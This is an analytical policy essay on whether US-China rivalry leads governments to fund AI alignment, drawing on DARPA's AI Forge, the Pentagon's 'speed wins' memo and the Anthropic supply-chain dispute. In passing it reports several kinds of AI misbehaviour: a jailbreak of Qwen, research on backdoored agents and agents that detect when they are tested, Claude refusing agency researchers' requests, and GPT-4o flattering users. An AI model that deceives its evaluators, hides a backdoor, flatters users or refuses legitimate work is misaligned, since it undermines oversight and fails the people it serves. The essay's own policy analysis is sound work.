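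China does have a new US$8 billion AI fund, but it is not an alignment fund. *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (Cao, 2025) reports that it buys stakes in companies working on computing power, algorithms, data and applications, with a particular interest in robots. The official whom Cao quotes on the fund's purposes doesn't mention safety research. The money comes from a larger state fund for the chip industry, and Beijing created the new fund days after Washington tightened its export controls on chips.

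Zhang (2026), a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* that the aim is self-sufficiency. She reads the fund's interest in DeepSeek as a way to coordinate the company's models with Chinese chips and the rest of the domestic supply chain.

The fund's purchases fit her account. Officials have not published a list, but Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) pieces together about 16 investments from company registers and press reports. After 21 months, disclosed spending totaled about 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the fund. It went to companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and the video generator Kling.

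One investment, in the cybersecurity company Chaitin, appears under a heading that could mean either "AI safety" or "AI security", because Chinese uses the same word for both. The newsletter ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* translates the word as "safety/security". The $8.2 billion is therefore a measure of China's industrial policy and is almost no guide to what China spends on alignment.

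### What "controllable" means

According to Rosenblatt and Berg, Chinese policy has emphasised "safe, reliable and controllable" AI since the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on China's World AI Conference of July 2026, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies agrees that controllability is a constant theme. But she says "control" can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A chatbot that never criticised the Communist Party, resisted hackers and ran on Chinese chips would be controllable in all three senses but could still lie about whether it had finished a task.

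Arcesati does see a change. At the conference, Xi Jinping spoke of AI systems' "loss of control", his first known reference to that risk for AI specifically. She doubts this yet amounts to concern about alignment as researchers abroad understand it. An essay published the day before in the Party's main theoretical journal had treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power.

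Political control and alignment overlap technically, because both require a model to do what its developer wants. Beijing has a strong motive to pursue political control, and the Jamestown Foundation (2025) describes Chinese policy as binding advanced models to Party-state governance. But China apparently hasn't yet mastered even this form of control, the one it wants most. The think tank AEI quotes another *Wall Street Journal* essay by Berg, who observed that China's censored chatbots "have proved difficult to contain within the party's ideological boundaries".

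### Chinese safety research

Chinese researchers published nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in the six months before *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) came out, and 11 groups did much of the work. Their subjects included making a model forget dangerous knowledge, which is close to what AE Studio is trying to do. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists Chinese papers from early 2025 on controlling systems more capable than people.

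Official support has been more cautious. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association's main job was to represent China abroad and that it did not appear to be set up to test advanced models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. A government that believed alignment would win the AI race would probably give that risk a higher priority.

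The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm found published safety results for 31 of them, and that only nine had results by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. Still, no major Chinese developer had released an advanced text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

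Chinese models have also been easy to misuse. The China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes how its staff got instructions for explosives and poisons from DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max. They got past Qwen's safeguards with a trick that people had been using on ChatGPT three years earlier.

Chinese AI companies began doing more about safety late in 2026. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests of the gravest risks, which no major Chinese company had done before. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether a model could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its latest Kimi model. Thorbecke attributes the change to debate abroad and growing pressure at home, where officials have announced plans for legislation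 covering AI's whole life cycle. She adds that a government obsessed with control has little reason to let autonomous machines act unchecked.

These developments make it harder to claim that China doesn't care about AI safety, but they don't support Rosenblatt and Berg's claim that Beijing "grasps" that alignment research accelerates capabilities. Chinese officials seem to value it for stability and for their standing abroad. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina, says Chinese leaders treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern while China's models lagged, and took more interest as the models approached the frontier. On her account, interest in safety followed capability, the reverse of the order Rosenblatt and Berg describe.

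### Rosenblatt's second essay

In December 2025 Rosenblatt treated China's insistence on control as a sign of strategic insight, but by July 2026 he was describing it as a handicap. In the essay that Hindustan Times carried as *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, he wrote that "America's edge is alignment" and that Beijing's doctrine of human control "caps its systems at the speed of Communist Party supervision". He could reconcile the two views by separating research that makes AI controllable from officials who supervise it, but he doesn't. And if supervision slows a system down, it is a form of alignment tax.

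His new argument is that as AI systems begin to build other AI systems, the country that trusts its models most can delegate the most work to them and improve fastest. This is a real advantage if the trust is justified. But a country that trusted its models too much would delegate just as freely, and it might stay ahead for years before anything went wrong, so justified trust might give a country no edge over misplaced trust until then.

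Rosenblatt proposes that America build the world's best open-weight model and remove its dangerous capabilities before release. The government would publish a standard requiring that those capabilities stay absent even when attackers try to restore them, and would commit to buying models that meet it. He offers AE Studio's own method, GRAM, as one way to meet the standard.

He reports that attackers who retrained models on dangerous material recovered almost all the capabilities that conventional methods had removed, while GRAM models resisted such retraining, and larger ones resisted more. He admits that nobody has yet used GRAM on a trillion-parameter model. In a press release, AE Studio (2026) adds that one modular model performed as well as several models trained separately from scratch, at every size it tested. The results suggest that removing dangerous knowledge need not reduce performance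 much, though they come from the company that would gain if Washington adopted the standard.

Rosenblatt points out that nobody can recall a Chinese model after its release. The same is true of the American model in the plan, which the Chinese army could download. The army would not get the weapons knowledge, but it would get everything else, including help with programming and planning. Rosenblatt accepts that the world will copy American AI and wants it to "copy the safe version". That could win America customers and influence, and make the world safer, but it gives up the exclusive military advantage that the December essay was about.

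It might also reduce misuse less than he hopes. He expects people to stop using dangerous models once a better free one exists. Most would, but a criminal who wanted help with a cyberattack would keep using whichever model still provided it.

### What safety rules would cost the American lead

Opponents of regulation often say that safety rules would make America lose the AI race. Scott Alexander, a blogger worried about catastrophic risks from AI, tried to estimate how much such rules would cost in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). He considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by Dean Ball, which mostly require developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test their models for abilities that could cause a catastrophe.

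Alexander began with two non-profit testing organisations, METR and Apollo Research, whose annual budgets he put at $5 million and $15 million. He supposed that similar testing would cost OpenAI $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more he expected it to spend on training GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would matter more, and suggested an estimate of 1% of training costs. He allowed another 1% for rules that would require outside audits and technology to verify the location of chips, which he thought campaigners would ask for next.

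He then compared this with America's computing power, which he put at ten times China's. A 2% increase in costs would reduce that to about 9.8 times. Alexander thinks a tenfold lead is worth one to two years. If each doubling of the computing lead adds the same amount of time, the rules would shorten America's lead by three to six days.

Chip exports matter far more on his figures. He cites a projection that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued. Selling China advanced chips could cut that advantage to about two times. He accuses people such as David Sacks of inconsistency for opposing safety rules in the name of the race while working to loosen export controls.

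Alexander isn't sure that safety rules would slow America down at all. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased models, which could help keep Chinese spies out. Chip tracking would make smuggling harder. And a small accident might cause a panic that leads to much heavier regulation, so rules that make such an accident less likely could save time overall.

Rohit Krishnan replied to Alexander in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He agrees with most of Alexander's points but thinks direct cost is the wrong measure. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of its 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, yet Krishnan says the department slows the business by much more. He argues that safety procedures would likewise make everyone else wait for approvals, and might put off talented young researchers. He also doubts that China will remain content to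 follow, since DeepSeek's founder believes in superintelligence and the Chinese government can redirect money quickly.

Krishnan does not measure the drag, and he concedes that Facebook presumably considers its lawyers worth having. But he identifies a real gap in Alexander's estimate. The 2% is a one-time cost, while slower work puts America further behind each year. If procedures made American developers 5% slower, they would lose about 18 days a year. At that rate, even the eight-month lead over DeepSeek that Fist estimated in 2025 would last about 13 years. If procedures made developers 25% slower, the lead would last less than three years. Krishnan's objection is therefore decisive only if the drag is very large or the race is very close.

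The race may have become closer since Alexander wrote. According to Rosenblatt, Moonshot claimed in July 2026 that its Kimi K3 trailed only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in overall performance. The White House alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 partly on Fable's answers. If so, some of China's progress came from copying, and American companies can't stay ahead of that simply by working faster.

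Alexander's estimate also covers only rules that require testing and disclosure. If officials held back a finished model for a month, that delay alone would cost five to ten times as much as all the rules in his estimate. In the summer of 2026, Sriram Krishnan, who was then leaving his post as a White House AI adviser, warned that government delays of several weeks "would probably be bad for American innovation" (quoted in Zvi, *AI #176 Part 2*).

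Rohit Krishnan ends up supporting some regulation, including whistleblower protection and testing before release, and asks people to debate specific rules instead of "safety". He also thinks that much AI safety work, such as stopping models from inventing facts or flattering users, is ordinary engineering that companies might call "product". That work requires neither a law nor rivalry with China.

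### Paying with money or with time

People more often infer from the rivalry that America shouldn't slow down. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) argues that a moratorium on new data centres would hand geopolitical rivals "a dangerous advantage". The Daily Wire's opinion piece *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers* objects to adopting Anthropic's safety regime as part of a strategy for beating China. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin summarises the reasoning as "if we slow down, China won't", and dismisses it as nonsense.

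Both inferences can be right, because alignment takes money and time, and rivalry affects the two differently. Suppose an army has developed an AI-controlled drone that will be in service for ten years. Each year, the drone is worth 10 points if it works as intended and −90 if an enemy subverts it. With a 20% chance of subversion, its average value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90, or −10 points a year. Alignment work would cut that chance to 5% and raise the average to 5.

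If no rival has such a drone, the army will leave its own in the hangar until the alignment work is done, and alignment is worth only 5 points a year to it. If a rival does have one, the army loses 20 points a year by going without, so it would rather use the unreliable drone. Alignment is then worth 15 points a year. This is a simplified version of Rosenblatt's argument, which is sound.

The same fear makes waiting more expensive, however:

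| Yearly cost of having no drone | What the army does with the unreliable drone | Longest delay it would accept for alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leaves it in the hangar | Anything under 10 years |
| 20 | Uses it | 6 years |
| 100 | Uses it | About 17 months |

If the research can continue while the unreliable drones are in service, a frightened army won't wait at all. It will pay for the research and run the risk in the meantime. Rivalry can therefore increase spending on alignment and also lead governments to deploy AI before the work is finished. (The race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which greater enmity leads to less safety, captures only the second effect.)

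The example assumes that the army knows the chance of subversion. An army that wrongly believed the chance was already 5% would see little reason to pay for alignment. Governments may also recognise a danger and still fail to act. In *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* (Ball, 2026), Ball and a former official from the other party say that the United States is competing with authoritarian powers for control of AI's future and yet "lacks a strong plan" to protect itself from the technology's dangers. Ball treats the rivalry as real, but evidently doesn't think it has produced enough protection by itself.

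### Interests the two countries share

A more reliable American drone helps America and hurts China, so Washington has strong reason to pay for the improvement and keep it secret. But the drone example leaves out AI failures that would hurt both countries. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, point out that a person in either country could use AI to engineer a pathogen or attack hospital networks, and that neither country gains from a race in which either's models could cause a catastrophe.

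A shared interest doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay. Suppose a precaution would cost each of two countries $60 billion, and would prevent an expected $50 billion of harm at home and another $50 billion in the other country. A country acting alone would spend $60 billion to save itself $50 billion, so it does nothing. If both acted, each would spend $60 billion and save $100 billion. This is an externality between governments, and no court can make one of them compensate the other.

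An agreement could solve the problem if each country could check that the other was keeping to it, but officials have made little progress towards one. Thorbecke reports that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. The Treasury Secretary added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, which Thorbecke calls the lowest imaginable bar. She expects more from each side's self-interest than from a formal accord. Lu likewise considers AI safety one of the few subjects on which the two countries' interests may be starting to overlap.

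Sharing research would be easier than agreeing on limits, because a country can give away a method for preventing disasters without trusting the recipient. A commentary published by LawAI goes further and proposes a joint American and Chinese laboratory, arguing that leaks between rivals are useful when both need joint progress. But such a laboratory would also share capabilities, which neither military is likely to accept.

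Many alignment methods raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A technique for detecting sleeper agents could prevent accidents in China but would also make Chinese weapons more dependable, so Washington would publish it only if it feared a shared disaster more than a stronger rival. Methods for keeping a public chatbot from helping to make a pathogen are easier to share because they do little for anyone's weapons, but the military is less likely to fund them for the same reason.

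## What the United States government has asked for and paid for

Rosenblatt and Berg argue that rivalry with China gives the US government a reason to pay for alignment. The Trump administration is a favourable test of whether a government will act on that reason, because it shares the tech right's views on China and regulation, and Dean Ball drafted much of its AI policy.

### The AI Action Plan

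The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. One section deals with interpretability, control and robustness, and the reasoning resembles Rosenblatt's. According to Breaking Defense, the drafters conceded that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence. They made three proposals:

- a research programme led by DARPA, with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI
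- a place for the same subjects in the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which guides agencies' research budgets
- hackathons, in which the Pentagon and other departments invite outside experts to look for weaknesses in AI systems

None of these proposals requires companies to do anything. The plan applies mainly to the government, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies. The plan also provides no money, because only Congress can appropriate federal funds. Agencies had to pay for the proposals from their existing budgets or ask Congress for more. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, welcomed the DARPA programme but wanted it to work on problems that industry neglects.

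### AI Forge

DARPA launched the programme as AI Forge in June 2026, for reasons O'Brien would have welcomed. In its research agenda, *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA argues that military AI has to meet demands that commercial AI doesn't, and that companies leave these problems "underfunded and under-explored" because they lack "immediate commercial payoff". DARPA thus rejects the strictest version of the tech-right argument, in which the market pays for everything, and agrees with Rosenblatt that public money has to fill gaps. It hopes its projects will reduce the risk enough for AI companies to invest in the same research later.

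The agenda covers many of the alignment problems that customers can't observe. DARPA wants ways to contain agents whose learned goals differ from their operators' intentions, and ways to detect a backdoor even when nobody can find the poisoned data that created it. It also wants tests that work on agents that can tell they are being tested, and estimates of rare, catastrophic failures as well as average performance. Eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen agencies helped choose the problems at a workshop in January.

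But DARPA mostly wants safety that doesn't make AI less useful to the military. It asks for containment and automatic correction that don't degrade an agent's performance. It also holds that the benefits of continual learning, in which a model keeps changing as it takes in new data, outweigh the risks, and it asks researchers to solve the resulting security problems. DARPA would not welcome a university team's finding that such systems are too dangerous to field. The agency does accept some trade-offs. For example, it suggests requiring advance approval only for an agent's riskiest actions, because checking every action would make the agent too slow.

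The sums are modest. DARPA expected to fund several projects a year, each lasting up to a year and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more, according to *AI Forge Program* (2026), its request for information from universities. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives a first-round limit of $1.5 million a project, plus cloud computing. That site, which serves as the programme's forum, listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects in late August 2026. In late October, DARPA's page on *AI Forge* reported nearly 130 responses from universities but no awards.

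Universities have to lead the projects, so a company like AE Studio could take part only as a partner. DARPA wants them to release their results under permissive open-source licences. That suits the economics of research that others can copy. It fits less well with the argument about beating China, because engineers at DeepSeek will be able to download the results, even though only American citizens and permanent residents may lead a project.

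### What Congress has done

The defence authorization act that Congress passed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, and a team to assess AI models. An authorization act gives a department instructions and permission to spend, but Congress provides the money through separate appropriations. No one would have to fund alignment research just because the committee recommended it.

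In February 2026 two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952). It would establish CAISI by law, making the centre harder for a future president to close. CAISI would help companies and agencies develop voluntary practices for assessing AI, using "publicly available or voluntarily provided information". Developers could therefore refuse to show it anything, so someone who opposes mandates could still support the bill. The bill would also give the centre many other jobs, including developing methods for labelling AI-generated content and listing occupations that need training, so even a well-funded CAISI might spend little on alignment.

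### How the sums compare

The Department of Energy promotes the use of AI in science through the Genesis Mission, the largest of the administration's civilian AI research programmes. UW–Madison News' *5 projects at UW–Madison aimed at transforming science and energy with AI* (2026) reports that the department made 278 first-phase awards. The university's five were worth between $500,000 and $750,000 each. If the others were similar, the first phase cost between $139 million and $209 million.

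The military sums are far larger, although the biggest are requests that Congress may not grant. In its *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2026), the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) requested a total of $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* and Puresource News report two of the amounts that concern AI. Puresource is an obscure site, so its figure needs some caution.

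| Programme | Purpose | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | Interpretability, control and robustness | Up to $1.5 million a project in the first round | Announced, with no awards reported by late October 2026 |
| Genesis Mission, first phase | AI for scientific research | Roughly $139 million to $209 million | Awarded by July 2026 |
| Military AI infrastructure | Computing for the armed forces | $4.2 billion | Requested for 2027 |
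| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | Drones and other autonomous weapons | $54.6 billion, of which $53 billion depends on a future bill | Requested for 2027 |

DARPA expects a new round of AI Forge about every six months. If it funded ten projects a round at the full $1.5 million each, a generous reading of "several" a year, it would spend $30 million a year, plus computing. The request for military AI infrastructure is 140 times as large, and the request for autonomous warfare is about 1,800 times as large.

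These ratios exaggerate the imbalance somewhat, because much of the autonomous-warfare money would buy hardware, which costs more than research. They also leave out other relevant programmes, such as DARPA's SABER, which looks for security weaknesses in battlefield AI, and some military work is secret. But a few more programmes the size of AI Forge would hardly change the comparison. The government does pay for alignment research, as the fifth premise predicts, but far less than it wants to spend on autonomous warfare.

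Britain committed a similar amount sooner, though its economy is about an eighth the size of America's. Its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from public, private and philanthropic partners. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, or roughly $36 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and was supporting some 60 projects in eight countries. The Alignment Project belongs to Britain's science ministry and gives money to researchers abroad, so a wish to beat China doesn't explain it very well. Governments evidently have other motives for funding alignment, and at least one of these led to funding sooner than the rivalry with China on which Rosenblatt relies.

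### "Speed wins"

The Pentagon's priorities are the strongest evidence against the fifth premise. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth sent his senior leaders an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). In it, he directed the department to treat military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

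Hegseth did not define alignment, but the more natural reading is that he meant the alignment of AI systems, since the memo is about how fast to deploy them. The Navy repeated the trade-off in its own strategy, and The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* also takes it to concern AI systems. Hegseth could conceivably have meant that offices should act before they all agree, since elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" to mean consistent with a policy.

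Hegseth ordered officials to arrange for the armed forces to get the newest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He told officials to measure how quickly they deployed AI, how much people used it and how it affected missions, then base future funding mainly on use and effect. A model that passed every ordinary exercise but contained a backdoor would score well on all three measures.

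The Pentagon has adopted commercial AI models quickly. The Decoder reports that GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to these models, grew from 80,000 daily users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. Many use it for office work, where a mistake usually does little harm, but others use it for military planning and combat operations.

Hegseth's ranking could be right. If a rival's advantage in AI would cause more deaths than unreliable American models would, an army should accept some unreliability, as the army with the drone does when it uses a flawed weapon because its enemy has one. It would still pay for research to fix the flaw, and Hegseth's department launched AI Forge in June. The memo therefore doesn't disprove the claim that rivalry makes governments fund alignment, but it does show that rivalry can make them unwilling to wait for the results.

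### The dispute over Claude

Hegseth also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications, and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. This led to a conflict with Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the two sides failed to agree.

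On 3 March 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let him keep the company's products out of Pentagon contracts and out of contractors' work on those contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for the company under one of the laws. The judge also found the designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic has challenged that decision.

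The appeals court's reasoning bears on what the government means by a reliable model. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. The Department of War feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. The majority considered this fear reasonable and held that the law did not require malice on Anthropic's part, though the dissenting judge thought it did. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority also accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain operations even if the company had no access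 to the model afterwards.

Alignment means pursuing what developers and users intend, and here the developer and the user disagreed. If Claude refused because Anthropic had trained it to, it was doing what its developer wanted but was unreliable from its user's point of view. A military buyer will pay for a model that obeys it, but has much less reason to pay for a limit that protects people under surveillance, who are not party to the sale. In this case, the buyer penalised a supplier for insisting on such a limit.

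That is different from opposing alignment research. Anthropic's two limits concerned what a customer could do with a working product, and the Pentagon could want both an interpretable model and complete freedom to use it. The courts also disagree about the motive for the designation. The California judge saw it as punishment for speech, while the appeals court attributed it to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and found no connection with the company's advocacy of AI safety. The case also does not show how the Pentagon would treat a supplier whose model asked for confirmation before an irreversible act because the Pentagon had requested that safeguard.

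The American right divided over the case. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which receives funding from Anthropic, supported the company on narrow grounds. In FAI's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Hwang and Roland (2026) argued that Congress had required the department to consult, give notice, allow a reply and explain in writing why no less intrusive measure would do. They did not defend Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude, and they asked the court to preserve the Pentagon's lawful powers. The appeals court agreed that the department had skipped mandatory steps but treated this as a harmless error, and it accepted that no less intrusive measure was available.

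The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, supported the government. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, explains the institute's view that private companies should not dictate the terms of war. After the California ruling, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, added that a company can't expect to become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This is a strong argument about who should decide how a democracy fights. But it means that a supplier that doubts its model is ready for autonomous weapons must either sell the model without restricting that use or not sell it at all.

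### Paying more for models that people can understand

The government could also use its purchases to encourage alignment. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that agencies prefer interpretable systems, especially for national security and other high-stakes work. When comparing bids, agencies would mark down systems whose inner workings are not understood.

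Suppose one developer offers an opaque model for $90 million and another offers an interpretable one for $96 million. If the agency adds $10 million to the opaque bid to reflect the risk, that bid is treated as $100 million and the interpretable model wins. If it adds only $5 million, the opaque model still wins. The preference therefore changes the outcome only if it exceeds what the interpretability work adds to the price, and taxpayers then pay that higher price.

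The proposal depends on ranking systems by how interpretable they are, which the federation admits is "currently challenging". It cites an industry estimate that reliably understanding the inside of a model could take five to ten years. DARPA also warns that automated tools could produce explanations that are "fluent but unfaithful". An agency that bought too early might reward the developer with the most persuasive account of its model, much as thumbs-up ratings rewarded GPT-4o for flattery. The federation therefore wants research and measurement standards as well as the preference, but it would apply the preference to the highest-stakes purchases in the meantime.

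Its list of other incentives includes advance market commitments, which avoid part of this problem. The government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if someone makes one that meets a published standard. Suppose it promised to pay $200 million for a tool that finds hidden backdoors in 95% of test models. A company with a 40% chance of success could expect $80 million on average, so it would be willing to invest up to that much. If every company failed, the government would owe nothing. Someone would still have to design a test that a tool could pass only if it could also find real backdoors.

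Rosenblatt's preferential contracts would work like the federation's. He and Berg also want major defence contracts to require suppliers to set aside computing power for alignment work, but the cost of that condition is harder to estimate because it depends heavily on how officials calculate the share. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At that rate, 1% of a full year's spending would be $179 million, nearly the full value of its Pentagon contract, so a company in its position would turn the contract down. If the 1% applied only to the computing used for the contract, the company could easily accept, but the research would get less than $2 million.

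The share of computing power that the government can reserve for alignment research on federal land is similarly limited by how much the land is worth to the company building there. If a company saved $400 million on a $10 billion computing centre by building on federal instead of private land, it would accept a reserve of up to about 4% of the centre's capacity. If the government required 5%, the company would build elsewhere and contribute nothing.

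### When a condition works like a mandate

A company can legally refuse any of these conditions, so none is formally a mandate, but whether it can refuse in practice depends on what it would lose. The Supreme Court has considered the same question about federal funding for states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), it allowed Congress to withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, a loss of less than half a percent of South Dakota's budget. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it rejected a threat to health funding worth more than 10% of a typical state's budget, which Chief Justice Roberts called "a gun to the head". These rulings protect only states, but the proportion of the budget at stake is a sensible test for companies too.

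By that test, the Pentagon's terms were not a mandate for Anthropic, which refused them. The $200 million contract was worth about 1% of the company's revenue for the first half of 2026. A drone start-up that earned four-fifths of its income from the Pentagon would have had to accept the terms or close.

Hegseth's designation then affected companies outside the contract. A defence contractor that used Claude to write software for the Pentagon might have to stop, even though its agreement with Anthropic had nothing to do with Anthropic's terms for the military. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the ruling could let agencies use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. A purchasing condition comes close to a mandate when a company that refuses it also loses its other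 customers. The designation does not go that far, because it covers only work for the Pentagon, and the same contractor can use Claude for its civilian business.

Officials can remove a safeguard from purchasing conditions as quickly as they can demand one, because these conditions have the flexibility that people who prefer them to laws usually like. Hegseth changed the Pentagon's criteria with a six-page memo. If a later secretary made interpretability the main criterion, the next one could drop it, and a developer that had spent years meeting the standard would have wasted much of its money. A company deciding whether to begin such research has to allow for that possibility. Companies can plan for a statute more easily because it is harder to pass and therefore harder to change.

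### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after losing in the appeals court, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Mondaq, the Pentagon's deadline for ending all its dealings with Anthropic was the next day. The government thus treated Anthropic as both a partner in making AI safe and a risk to national security in the same week.

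The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor with access to confidential records might find faults that customers can't see, and a board committee could report them to people with the authority to delay a release. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. If each company chooses its own auditor, Weil's objection to developers hiring their own referees applies. The companies would pay for the work themselves, so the accord adds nothing to public spending on alignment.

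Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton can ask a company for its audit, but the accord gives him no legal way to get it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, so it might act against a company that publicly claimed to follow the accord and didn't, which would give companies a reason to promise less.

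The government could strengthen the accord without a new law by buying AI only from companies that had passed an independent audit, since most of the signatories sell to the government or want to. Hegseth's criteria for suppliers would first have to change. As they stand, an audit that kept a new model from the armed forces for more than 30 days after its release would count against the company.
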